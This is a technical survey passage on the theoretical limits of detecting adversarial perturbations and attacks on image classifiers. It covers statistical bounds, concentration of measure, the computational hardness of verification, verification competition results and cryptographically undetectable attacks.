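Attackers can also bring distributions together by adding noise. Suppose two images are an ℓ2 distance d apart, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. If d equals σ, the total variation distance between the noisy results is about 0.38, so the two error rates of any test add up to at least about 62%. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues used this effect in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) to attack watermarks, which are faint marks that a generator adds to its images. Their attack adds noise and then removes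 it with an image generator. Removing the noise cannot increase the total variation distance, so the limit still holds.

Neither result directly covers adversarial perturbations. An attacker who leaves clean images unchanged matches their distribution perfectly but gains nothing. A limit on detecting perturbations therefore has to specify what the attacker must change or achieve.

### Altering random numbers without a trace

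*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers a sample of n independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker sees the whole sample before changing any of it and must make changes of a given size. A tester sees only the result and must decide whether someone altered it.

In the simplest case, the data's distribution is the same in every direction from the origin, and the attacker must move each data point by an ℓ2 distance of exactly R. The attacker picks a random point that is at distance R from the original and equally far from the origin. Such a point exists whenever the original is at least R/2 from the origin, and the new point has exactly the same distribution as untouched data. When each data point consists of 3,072 numbers, its distance from the origin is almost always close to 55, so the attacker can move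 it by 100 and no test will do noticeably better than guessing.

In Smirnov's main case, the attacker can raise or lower each number by a fixed amount a, or leave it unchanged. Detection depends on how many numbers stay unchanged. The tester can divide the number line into intervals of width a and colour them alternately black and white, with the interval around 0 black. Every change then moves a number into an interval of the other colour. For a = 2, about 68.5% of untouched numbers land in black intervals and 31.5% in white ones.

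This difference is also the threshold for detection. If the attacker must keep the share of unchanged numbers below 37% by any fixed margin, then with enough numbers the tester can make both error rates as small as desired. If the attacker may leave slightly more than 37% unchanged, some attack defeats every test. For a = 1, the threshold falls to about 0.9%.

If the attacker must change every number, a has to shrink as n grows for the attack to stay hidden. Smirnov writes a = c/√(ln n). Reliable detection is possible if c is above π and impossible if c is below π/√2, or about 2.22; the range in between remains open. For n = 3,072, these thresholds give a ≈ 1.11 and a ≈ 0.78, although the theorem applies only in the limit of large n.

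An attacker who chooses the changes before seeing the data is much easier to catch. Such changes increase the sum of squares, so the tester can detect them if a shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/4), which is about 0.13 for n = 3,072. Seeing the data first therefore helps the attacker much more than knowing the tester's method, which gives little or no advantage.

Real images lack the symmetry that these attacks exploit. Smirnov's attacker also only has to alter the data, whereas an adversarial perturbation must make a classifier give a wrong output.

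### What a successful attack reveals

An attack is easier to detect in principle because it must cause an error. Let P and Q be the distributions of clean and attacked images. Suppose that every image has one true label, and let E be the set of images that a classifier mislabels. P(E) is small if the classifier is accurate, and Q(E) is large if the attack succeeds without changing the true labels. The total variation distance between P and Q is at least Q(E) − P(E).

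For example, if the classifier mislabels 5% of clean images and 90% of attacked ones, the distance is at least 0.85. The detector that achieves this gap rejects exactly the images the classifier gets wrong. To build it, the designer would need to know the correct labels, and finding those is the original problem of robust classification.

The total variation bound therefore can't rule out good detectors when the classifier is accurate and attacks preserve true labels. The bound matters most when images are ambiguous or when the attacker's budget is large enough to turn an image of one class into a genuine image of another, as in the example on the line at a budget of 1.

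### Detectors built without knowledge of the attack

The detector that achieves the total variation bound depends on Q, which designers usually do not know. Several no-free-lunch theorems show that no single detector works well against every possible Q.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, studied detectors that judge whether an image is unfamiliar from a single number, such as its probability under the distribution P of familiar images. They proved that even if the detector knows P exactly, there is a different distribution Q for which its detection rate equals its false positive rate. The proof assumes that different images often share the same number.

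Suppose P gives four images probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, while Q gives 60% to the first and 40% to the third. Under both distributions, 60% of draws are images with probability 30% under P, and the rest are images with probability 20% under P. A detector that uses only an image's probability under P therefore does no better than guessing, although the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.5. The theorem covers decisions about single images. A test on a large batch from Q could detect that the second and fourth images never appear.

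Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles sometimes assign higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the models, because a photograph collection such as CIFAR-10 would rarely contain a house number. The limit in the theorem would remain even without such errors.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a learner that sees only normal data can approach the best detector available to it. They required a single learning method to succeed for every pair of normal and unfamiliar distributions, with error that shrinks at a common rate as data accumulate. They proved that no method can meet this requirement if the available detectors include at least two that flag different inputs.

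One obstacle is that the distributions of normal and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so the same image could come from either. The best detector accepts that image if nearly all future inputs are normal and rejects it if nearly all are unfamiliar. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine whether to accept the image.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even without overlap. Their result covers detector classes that have finite VC dimension (a measure of how rich a class is) and can both reject any given input and accept infinitely many inputs. Ordinary neural networks of fixed size usually have finite VC dimension, which is normally enough for learning to succeed in standard classification.

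The non-overlapping case is learnable when there are finitely many possible inputs and the class of detectors is rich enough. Fixed-size images with 8-bit pixels meet the first condition. With a single normal class, meeting the second requires the detector class to contain almost every possible function on those images, far more than a practical network can represent. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive if the amount of data needed may differ from case to case, so part of the difficulty comes from requiring one guarantee for all cases.

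Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a similar limit for backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker alters training data so that the model errs when an image contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Pichler and colleagues give the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution, but no information about the backdoored one. They also assume the two distributions are far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for some small β.

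If the number of possible data values is infinite, the detector can still do no better than guess for some pair of distributions. If there are only K possible values, the training set must contain at least roughly √(βK) examples. For example, suppose clean data are spread evenly over all K values, and backdoored data over a randomly chosen fraction β of them. Until some value appears twice, the backdoored data look just like clean data. With K equal to a trillion and β = 0.001, repeats become likely only after tens of thousands of examples.

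Images can take a vast number of possible values. For CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, the bound requires at least 10^3697 training examples. A bound of the same form applies to deciding whether a single input carries a trigger.

These theorems show that a detector needs some assumption about the attack, such as a perturbation budget. They don't directly limit the detection of perturbed images, because they let Q be almost anything, while a perturbation budget keeps each attacked image close to a clean one. The designer can also generate attacks within the budget and train on them. The backdoor theorem also allows any clean distribution, including one in which all pixel patterns are equally likely and almost every image looks like static.

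### Concentration of measure

For a known perturbation budget, some limits follow from high-dimensional geometry. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in a high-dimensional cube. Nearly all the volume of such a cube tends to lie close to any set that fills at least half of it, a property called concentration of measure.

An image of pure static can be modeled as 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A simple classifier could label it "dark" if their average is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. The average typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.005, so an attacker can usually change the label by shifting every number by about that much. This moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.29, while the two most distant possible images are about 55 apart. With more pixels, that maximum distance grows, but the typical distance to the classifier's boundary stays at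 about 0.29.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* extends this reasoning to classifiers of any shape. The theorem has two conditions on a class c:

- The classifier assigns c to at most half of the cube's volume. At most one class can violate this condition.
- The probability density of images in c never exceeds some number U_c. Evenly spread static has U_c = 1, and images crowded into a smaller region have a higher value.

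Then a random image from c is misclassified, or has an adversarial perturbation within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The proof uses the part of the cube to which the classifier gives some other label. This part fills at least half the cube, so the points more than ε away from it have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only images among those points are safe, and the density is at most U_c, so the probability of drawing a safe image is at most U_c times that volume.

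Published versions of the formula differ. The original theorem has exp(−2πε²). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) checks the proof and identifies this as a misprint. A summary page from the University of Maryland omits ε from the denominator. That version is wrong for very small budgets. With U_c = 1 and almost no perturbation, it implies that every classifier fails on about 84% of the class, but a classifier can get half of it right.

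The radius-doubling step from the previous section turns a limit for classifiers at ε into one for detectors at 2ε. The half-cube condition then applies to the classifier constructed from the detector. The table gives the smallest share of a class on which the system must fail:

| Classifier's budget | Detector's budget | U_c = 1 | U_c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 85.5% | No guarantee |
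| 1 | 2 | 99.3% | No guarantee |
| 2 | 4 | Over 99.99% | 72.2% |
| 2.5 | 5 | Over 99.99% | 99.98% |

A millionfold increase in density raises the necessary perturbation budget only modestly, because the exponential term falls quickly as the budget grows. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* suggests that a "don't know" option could escape the theorem, since a classifier might then label only a tiny part of the cube. Tramèr's theorem implies that this option can at most double the necessary budget, as long as rejecting clean images counts as an error.

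The bound also depends on the metric. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it is below zero even when U_c = 1, so it guarantees nothing. A separate theorem covers attackers who may change a few of the numbers in an image by any amount. With U_c = 1 and 3,072 numbers per image, changing 128 of them is enough to defeat any classifier on about 99% of the class.

### Why real images may escape the bound

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube and U_c is very large.

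Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For 30 classes of food photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about 10 to the power −1,094. U_c must then be at least 10 to the power 1,094, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28. An attacker allowed changes that large could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the theorem isn't needed to show that classifiers fail at that ε.

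The estimate is rough. Each class of 500 photographs was expanded to 30,000 with flips, crops and similar edits to provide enough images for the calculation, and a real class might extend beyond the resulting box. But the volume would have to be hundreds of orders of magnitude larger before the theorem applied to small perturbations.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a very small volume. People recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that natural images meet this condition. The condition does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes can each occupy a tiny volume and still lie close together.

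High resolution does not make a task fundamentally harder either. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* considers MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. The ℓ2 distance needed to defeat every classifier and the ℓ2 norm of the image both grow by exactly a factor of b. The proof converts a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by resizing the input.

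Trained networks may behave differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used photographs of vegetable seeds to measure the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For a classifier based on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the change needed fell tenfold as the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They found the same general trend across 192 networks, but could not tell whether it comes from the data or from the networks' design.

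*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits from samples of real datasets and concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Classifiers and detectors could therefore improve before reaching these limits.

### Errors on the data surface

Some detectors assume that adversarial images lie off the data surface, the thin region of the cube that contains natural images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data whose surface they knew exactly. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other lies on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

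They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so every altered point stayed in its original class. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

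Concentration of measure explains how a network's errors can be rare but still close to typical inputs. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest error, for a given error rate. In 500 dimensions, their approximation of this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and about 0.23 for one error in ten million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the limit.

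The limit does not apply if the network makes no errors. A simpler network, whose form suited the task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly given unlimited training data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised model with the spheres' rotational symmetry built in would also have no adversarial examples.

Real images may not follow the same rule. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of images but was on average 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The network could therefore become much more robust without a lower error rate.

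Gilmer and colleagues conclude from the spheres experiment that there is no hope of finding a characteristic that marks adversarial examples as the result of tampering. Any detector that only checks whether a point lies on the data surface does fail in this experiment. But the errors occupy a tiny part of the sphere, so a distribution of successful attacks is almost completely separate from the clean distribution. A detector could catch every error by measuring each point's distance from the centre and rejecting the point whenever the network's label didn't match that distance. However, anyone who had that rule could use it to classify the points without the network.

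## The computational cost of checking one image

Photographs have no rule as simple as distance from the centre of a sphere, but a detector can reject an image if the classifier's label changes anywhere within a distance ε of it. Tramèr's construction uses this test, and his proof that it catches attacks holds whatever the images look like. But the proof assumes the detector searches everything within that distance exactly, and for some networks every known method of doing so would take an astronomically long time.

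### Three classes of problem

Complexity theory studies how the cost of solving a problem grows with its size. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, which here consists of the network, the image and ε. Three classes of yes-or-no questions matter for the detection rule:

- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this image have an adversarial perturbation within ε?" is one, because the perturbed image is the proof. Anyone can measure its distance and run the classifier on it.
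- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Does the label stay the same everywhere within ε?" is one. A single counterexample proves the "no", but a "yes" may have no short proof.
- Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there an A such that every B passes a quick test?" An example is whether some choice of parameters makes a network keep its label under every perturbation within ε.

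A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Recognising computer viruses of bounded length is also NP-complete (see the later section).

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is the operation max(0, x), which many neural networks apply after each layer of weighted sums. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extended the result to adversarial perturbations of ReLU classifiers: finding one is NP-complete, proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and finding parameters that make the network robust, even for a single image, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

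### How a formula becomes a network

The proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true, where each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". If a computer can quickly turn any such formula into an attack problem with the same answer, then a fast method for finding attacks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

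Take an image with two pixels, a and b, where 0 (black) means false and 1 (white) means true. Katz and colleagues compute each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The result is 1 if any term is true and 0 if all are false. For a formula with three clauses, the network gives:

| a, b | a or b | (not a) or b | (not a) or (not b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
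| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the image with a black and b white satisfies all three clauses. If we add a fourth clause, "a or (not b)", that image fails it, so no black-and-white image reaches a total of 4.

If both pixels are grey, with value 1/2, every clause outputs 1 and the network reaches a total of 4, even though no assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude grey values by requiring max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and a small number δ, but a pixel at 1/2 gives 0 and passes. Requiring the sum to equal δ would work, because only pixels at 0 or 1 give that value. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

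Marro and Lombardi round each pixel instead, so that values above 1/2 count as true and all others as false. Two ReLUs are enough for this when pixel values have limited precision. Their classifier outputs class 1 if the rounded pixels satisfy the formula and class 0 otherwise, except that the image with every pixel at exactly 1/2 always gets class 0. (Their printed formula for "or" always outputs 1, but the clause formula above can replace it.)

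The attacker starts from that grey image with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2, which is enough to reach every image. A perturbation that changes the label therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. In the example with three clauses, the attacker turns pixel a black and pixel b white. With the fourth clause added, no attack exists, so the detection rule should accept the grey image. Two variables give only four combinations, which are easy to try, but 100 variables give about 10^30.

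For the result on training, the designer sets some of the variables as parameters and the attacker sets the others as pixels. Suppose the designer controls a and the attacker controls b. With the three clauses in the table, no value of b satisfies the formula if the designer chooses a = 1. Without the middle clause, the formula is true whenever a and b differ, so the attacker can make it true whichever value the designer chooses.

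If this third problem is harder than the other two, robust training is harder in the worst case than attacking. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps to explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. The explanation is plausible, but the proof constrains training differently from how it is constrained in practice. A network with all its weights at zero gives every image the same label and is perfectly robust, so the training problem is hard only if a further rule limits which parameters are valid. The proof uses a rule that forces them to be 0 or 1, while real training has other constraints, such as accuracy on clean images.

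### Counter-Attack

The result on training does not cover defences that run when an image arrives. Marro and Lombardi's example of such a defence, Counter-Attack, applies the detection rule directly by attacking every incoming image. If the attack finds a different label within ε, the system flags the image for a person or a slower model to examine. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

With an exact search, no attack within ε can succeed. If an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to z and the classifier labels the two differently, then x lies within ε of z, so the search from z must find a differently labeled image. (The published theorem is stated for distances "greater than or equal to" ε, but the proof covers distances up to ε.) The guarantee holds for any classifier, whereas Tramèr's version searches only half as far and relies on the classifier being robust at that smaller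 distance.

The guarantee extends to other distances, though often only for small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a search with an ℓ2 radius of 1 also stops ℓ∞ attacks up to about 4.6/255, but a search with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 stops ℓ2 attacks only up to 0.03.

An attacker with a budget larger than ε has to find an image that gets a wrong label and keeps that label everywhere within ε. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Running the defence requires solving an NP-complete problem for each image, so in the worst case the defence is harder to beat than to run, the reverse of the asymmetry they found for training. They also proved that attacking a classifier is at most one level of the polynomial hierarchy harder than running it, so the gap cannot be wider.

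The reversal protects fewer images than it seems to. In the earlier example on the line, with a search radius of 0.45, an attacker can move the A image at 0.3 to 0.96, where the detector accepts it as B, but the detector already rejects the unmodified image at 0.3. By Tramèr's midpoint argument, no attack with a budget up to 2ε can succeed on an image that the detector accepts when clean, so only images that it would reject anyway are vulnerable. The hardness proof for ℓ∞ attacks also starts from an image that the detector rejects. For budgets far above ε, Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice.

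### A stable label can be wrong

Counter-Attack checks whether a label is stable, so an image can pass with the wrong label. For example, a picture of an airplane passes if a cat-or-dog classifier labels it and every similar image "dog", and every image passes if the classifier labels everything "dog".

Like Tramèr's detector, Counter-Attack labels a clean image correctly only if the classifier is right everywhere within the search radius, so its robust risk with detection at ε equals the plain classifier's robust risk at ε. Its benefits are that it refuses to answer where it might have given a wrong label, and that the same risk also holds at a budget of 2ε.

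### Replacing the exact search

Most attacks are heuristic, like the gradient searches described earlier. If Counter-Attack uses one, the label really does change near every image it flags, but it may miss some perturbed images. Methods that compute a safe distance around an image can underestimate that distance and reject images with stable labels. A later section covers these certificates, which need less computation than an exact search. A system could combine the two methods and run the exact search only on images that neither settles.

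Marro and Lombardi measured how closely heuristic attacks estimate the distance to the nearest image with a different label. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they tested nine small networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For every image, they took the shortest distance found by any of seven methods, one of which only added random noise, and compared it with the exact distance from a solver.

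| Attack settings | MNIST, average overestimate | CIFAR-10, average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Balanced (faster) | 4.65% | 2.04% |

On CIFAR-10, about 98% of the estimates were within 1/255 (one 8-bit step) of the exact distance. The errors were regular enough that a linear formula could correct most of them. The balanced attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer, while the strong attacks and the exact solver together took around 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

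The networks were small and weak, reaching only 48% to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training. The averages also exclude about 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, for which the solver did not find the exact distance, and those may be the hardest cases. More importantly, all the images were ordinary test images. An adaptive attacker would look for the rare image on which the heuristic search fails, and a low average error does not rule out such images.

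In the worst case, even a rough estimate of the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured perturbations by ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. They proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

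### How much the hardness results cover

All these results depend on unproved conjectures. If P equals NP, fast algorithms exist for all three classes. The claim that robust training is harder than attacking depends on the stronger conjecture that Σ₂ᴾ is larger than NP.

These results also describe the worst case over all networks, and their proofs use networks built to encode formulas. Researchers have therefore asked whether simpler or less contrived networks are easier to check. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for such networks, checking an upper limit on the output is coNP-hard over any search region with an interior, whatever its shape. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-completeness for several definitions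 of robustness, including one that limits how fast the output may change.

Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to the network's ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once we know which ReLUs do which, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly search for an attack. The problem is therefore easy in theory if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but in practice even 300 ReLUs can combine these two behaviors in up to 2^300 ways, or about 10^90.

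Few patterns may occur when the input has few dimensions, but images have thousands. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a network with ℓ layers and d inputs ever gives a positive output. The algorithms it describes take about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where N is the length of the problem's description. With three layers and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the exponent is 6,144. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, as many researchers conjecture, no algorithm's exponent can grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)² when ℓ and d increase together.

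Another possibility is that the hard networks depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this mathematically by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. It starts from the NP-hard problem of distinguishing formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail under every choice of values. The network uses four ReLUs per clause, and its highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

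With m clauses, the highest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, if an exact verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, a randomized algorithm could use it to solve every NP problem quickly. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

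### How far exact verification scales

Exact verifiers avoid trying most of the patterns. They first calculate the range of values that each ReLU's input can take within the permitted distance. If the range does not include 0, that ReLU is either always on or always off. For each of the others, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, and it discards a case as soon as the bounds for that case rule out an attack.

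In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested this kind of splitting on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs but only five inputs. Single robustness checks took between one second and four hours. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers in this annual competition solved all 186 standard checks on the same family of networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

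The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the checks in the main track by finding either a proof or a counterexample, although almost a third of those checks concerned a sentence classifier with only 30 inputs. Its results on four sets of image classifiers were:

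| Images and type of network | Parameters | Time limit per check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

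The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a check is. Some of the VGG-16 checks let the attacker change only a single pixel, while the transformer checks allow every pixel to change by 1/255. The designers of the first three sets also removed images that a simple method could prove safe, so an ordinary sample of images would be easier to check. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but almost none of the images in that set have known attacks, so there is little chance of catching a false proof.

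The competition also includes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, which its organisers turned into networks much as in the example above. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, so NP-completeness does not prevent exact answers for problems of moderate size.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample in the main track, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network runs with limited precision. An image very close to the decision boundary can get different labels from different software.

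A larger test by one of the organisers comes closest to trying the detection rule in practice. It covered six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 83.5% of clean images correctly, but the verifier could prove only 66.0% both correct and stable within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255. A detector that used this verifier and rejected every image on which it timed out would therefore reject or mislabel about a third of clean images. For a similar network at 8/255, it would reject or mislabel almost two thirds.

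## Attacks that no efficient detector can recognize

When exact checking takes too long, a detector has to rely on faster tests. Attackers may be able to exploit this, because attacked inputs can differ greatly from clean ones even when every fast test gives almost the same results on both.

### How encryption hides a difference

A stream cipher can encrypt an all-black CIFAR-10 image, whose 3,072 pixel values occupy 24,576 bits, with a random 128-bit key. The cipher stretches the key into a long string of random-looking bits and combines it with the image, so the result looks like static. Truly random static can be any of 2^24,576 images, but the cipher can turn the black image into at most 2^128 of them, one for each key.

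The total variation distance between encrypted black images and real static is therefore almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited time could list every image the cipher can produce, reject only those, and almost never make a mistake. But no computer can try all 2^128 keys, and if the cipher is secure, no faster method does noticeably better than guessing, so the two distributions are computationally indistinguishable.

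An encrypted black image doesn't make a classifier err, so it isn't an attack. Attacks that fool an accurate classifier without changing the true labels must be statistically far from clean data, as explained in the section on statistical limits. But they might still differ from clean data in a way that no fast detector can recognize.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied when such attacks exist. In their model, the defender trains a classifier f and gives it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. The defender then accepts the batch or flags it. The attacker may send any inputs at all, so there is no perturbation budget, and ε stands for an error rate here. A defence must have three properties, each with a stated probability:

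- Correctness: f mislabels at most a share ε of clean inputs.
- Completeness: the defender accepts a batch of clean inputs.
- Soundness: for any batch the attacker sends, either f mislabels at most a share 7ε of it or the defender flags it.

A transferable attack produces batches of inputs for which every defender of a given size gets more than a fraction 2ε of the labels wrong and cannot tell the batch from clean data. The attacker needs no access to the defender's model.

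A watermark is a classifier paired with a batch of inputs that its users can't tell from clean data. These users get more than a fraction 2ε of the batch wrong, while someone who trains a separate model gets most of it right. An owner could use the batch to identify stolen copies, but it would also be an undetectable attack on honest users of the classifier.

Głuch and colleagues proved that every learning task has at least one of the three. They measure computing power by circuit size, which is the number of elementary logic operations in a computation. In the January 2026 version of the theorem, a circuit of size about √S / log S must be able to learn the task to error ε. The sizes are then:

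| | Size needed to produce it | Opponents it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Users smaller than about √S / log S |
| Defence | About S | Attackers smaller than about √S / log S |
| Transferable attack | S | Defenders up to size S |

If S is a trillion operations, √S / log S is about 25,000, ignoring constant factors. Głuch and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, a defender who expects an attacker capable of T operations should plan to perform about T².

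### The game behind the theorem

The proof sets up a game between two players whose circuits have size s, which is about √S / log S. The attacker submits a classifier and a batch. The defender receives either that batch or a clean one, with equal probability, then labels the inputs and decides whether to raise a flag.

The defender wins on the attacker's batch by labelling it well or flagging it, and on a clean batch by labelling it well without flagging it. The defender also wins if the attacker's classifier is inaccurate. Each player has finitely many circuits to choose from, so the game has a fixed value when both may randomise, as in the coin-tossing game described earlier.

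If the defender has a strategy that wins at least 19/24 of the time (about 79%), that strategy gives a defence. The defender trains an accurate classifier f, runs the strategy on the incoming batch, and flags the batch if the strategy flags it or if the strategy's labels differ from f's on more than a 3ε fraction of the inputs. If the strategy mislabels at most a 2ε fraction of an accepted batch, f mislabels at most a 5ε fraction, which is within the permitted 7ε.

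If the defender wins less often, the attacker has a strategy that produces an accurate classifier, along with batches that the classifier's users can neither label well nor recognise. This strategy is a watermark if someone who trains a separate model of size S can label those batches, and a transferable attack otherwise.

The square root arises because a single circuit that implements a randomised strategy is larger than the circuits it mixes. A player's best strategy may mix a huge number of circuits, but a theorem by Lipton and Young shows that a mixture of roughly s log s circuits is nearly as good. A single circuit containing all of these has size about s², ignoring logarithmic factors, so S must be about s².

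The theorem's guarantees are weak. The defence accepts a clean batch with a probability of at least 54% and misses a damaging one with a probability of at most 46%, while a coin toss would give 50% for both. The transferable attack has to push the error above 2ε only one time in eight, and a detector may still guess correctly up to 79% of the time. As stated, the theorem rules out recognition by any detector up to size S, but the proof covers only detectors up to about √S / log S, because the game includes no larger ones. A task might also have a defence at one input length and a transferable attack at another.

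### Encrypted points on a circle

Głuch and colleagues also constructed a task with a much stronger transferable attack. The task starts with points on a circle, which a hidden line through the centre divides into two classes. Half of the examples give a point and its class unencrypted, and the other half give both encrypted.

The task uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A defender who has learned the line from the open examples can therefore apply it to an encrypted point and return an encrypted label. The attack has three steps:

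1. Learn the line from about 1/ε open examples.
2. Choose random points close to where the line crosses the circle, from a zone that covers about a share ε of it.
3. Encrypt these points and mix them with about as many ordinary open points.

The defender's size limit is of order 1/ε², while the attacker's is roughly 1/ε. But the defender's limit also restricts how many examples it can read. A learner given K examples will almost always mislabel at least 1/(2K) of the circle, because too few of the examples fall close to the line.

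Suppose that ε is 1% and that the defender can read 500 examples, so its error on ordinary points is at least 0.1%. These errors lie in a zone near the line that covers about 1% of the circle, so the defender mislabels about one point in ten there. Half of the attacker's inputs come from this zone, so the defender gets about 5% of the batch wrong, well above the limit of 2ε, which is 2%. In general, an overall error of 10ε² becomes 10ε inside the zone and 5ε across the batch. The defender cannot do better inside the zone, because points outside it are easy to label and the overall error would then fall below its lower limit.

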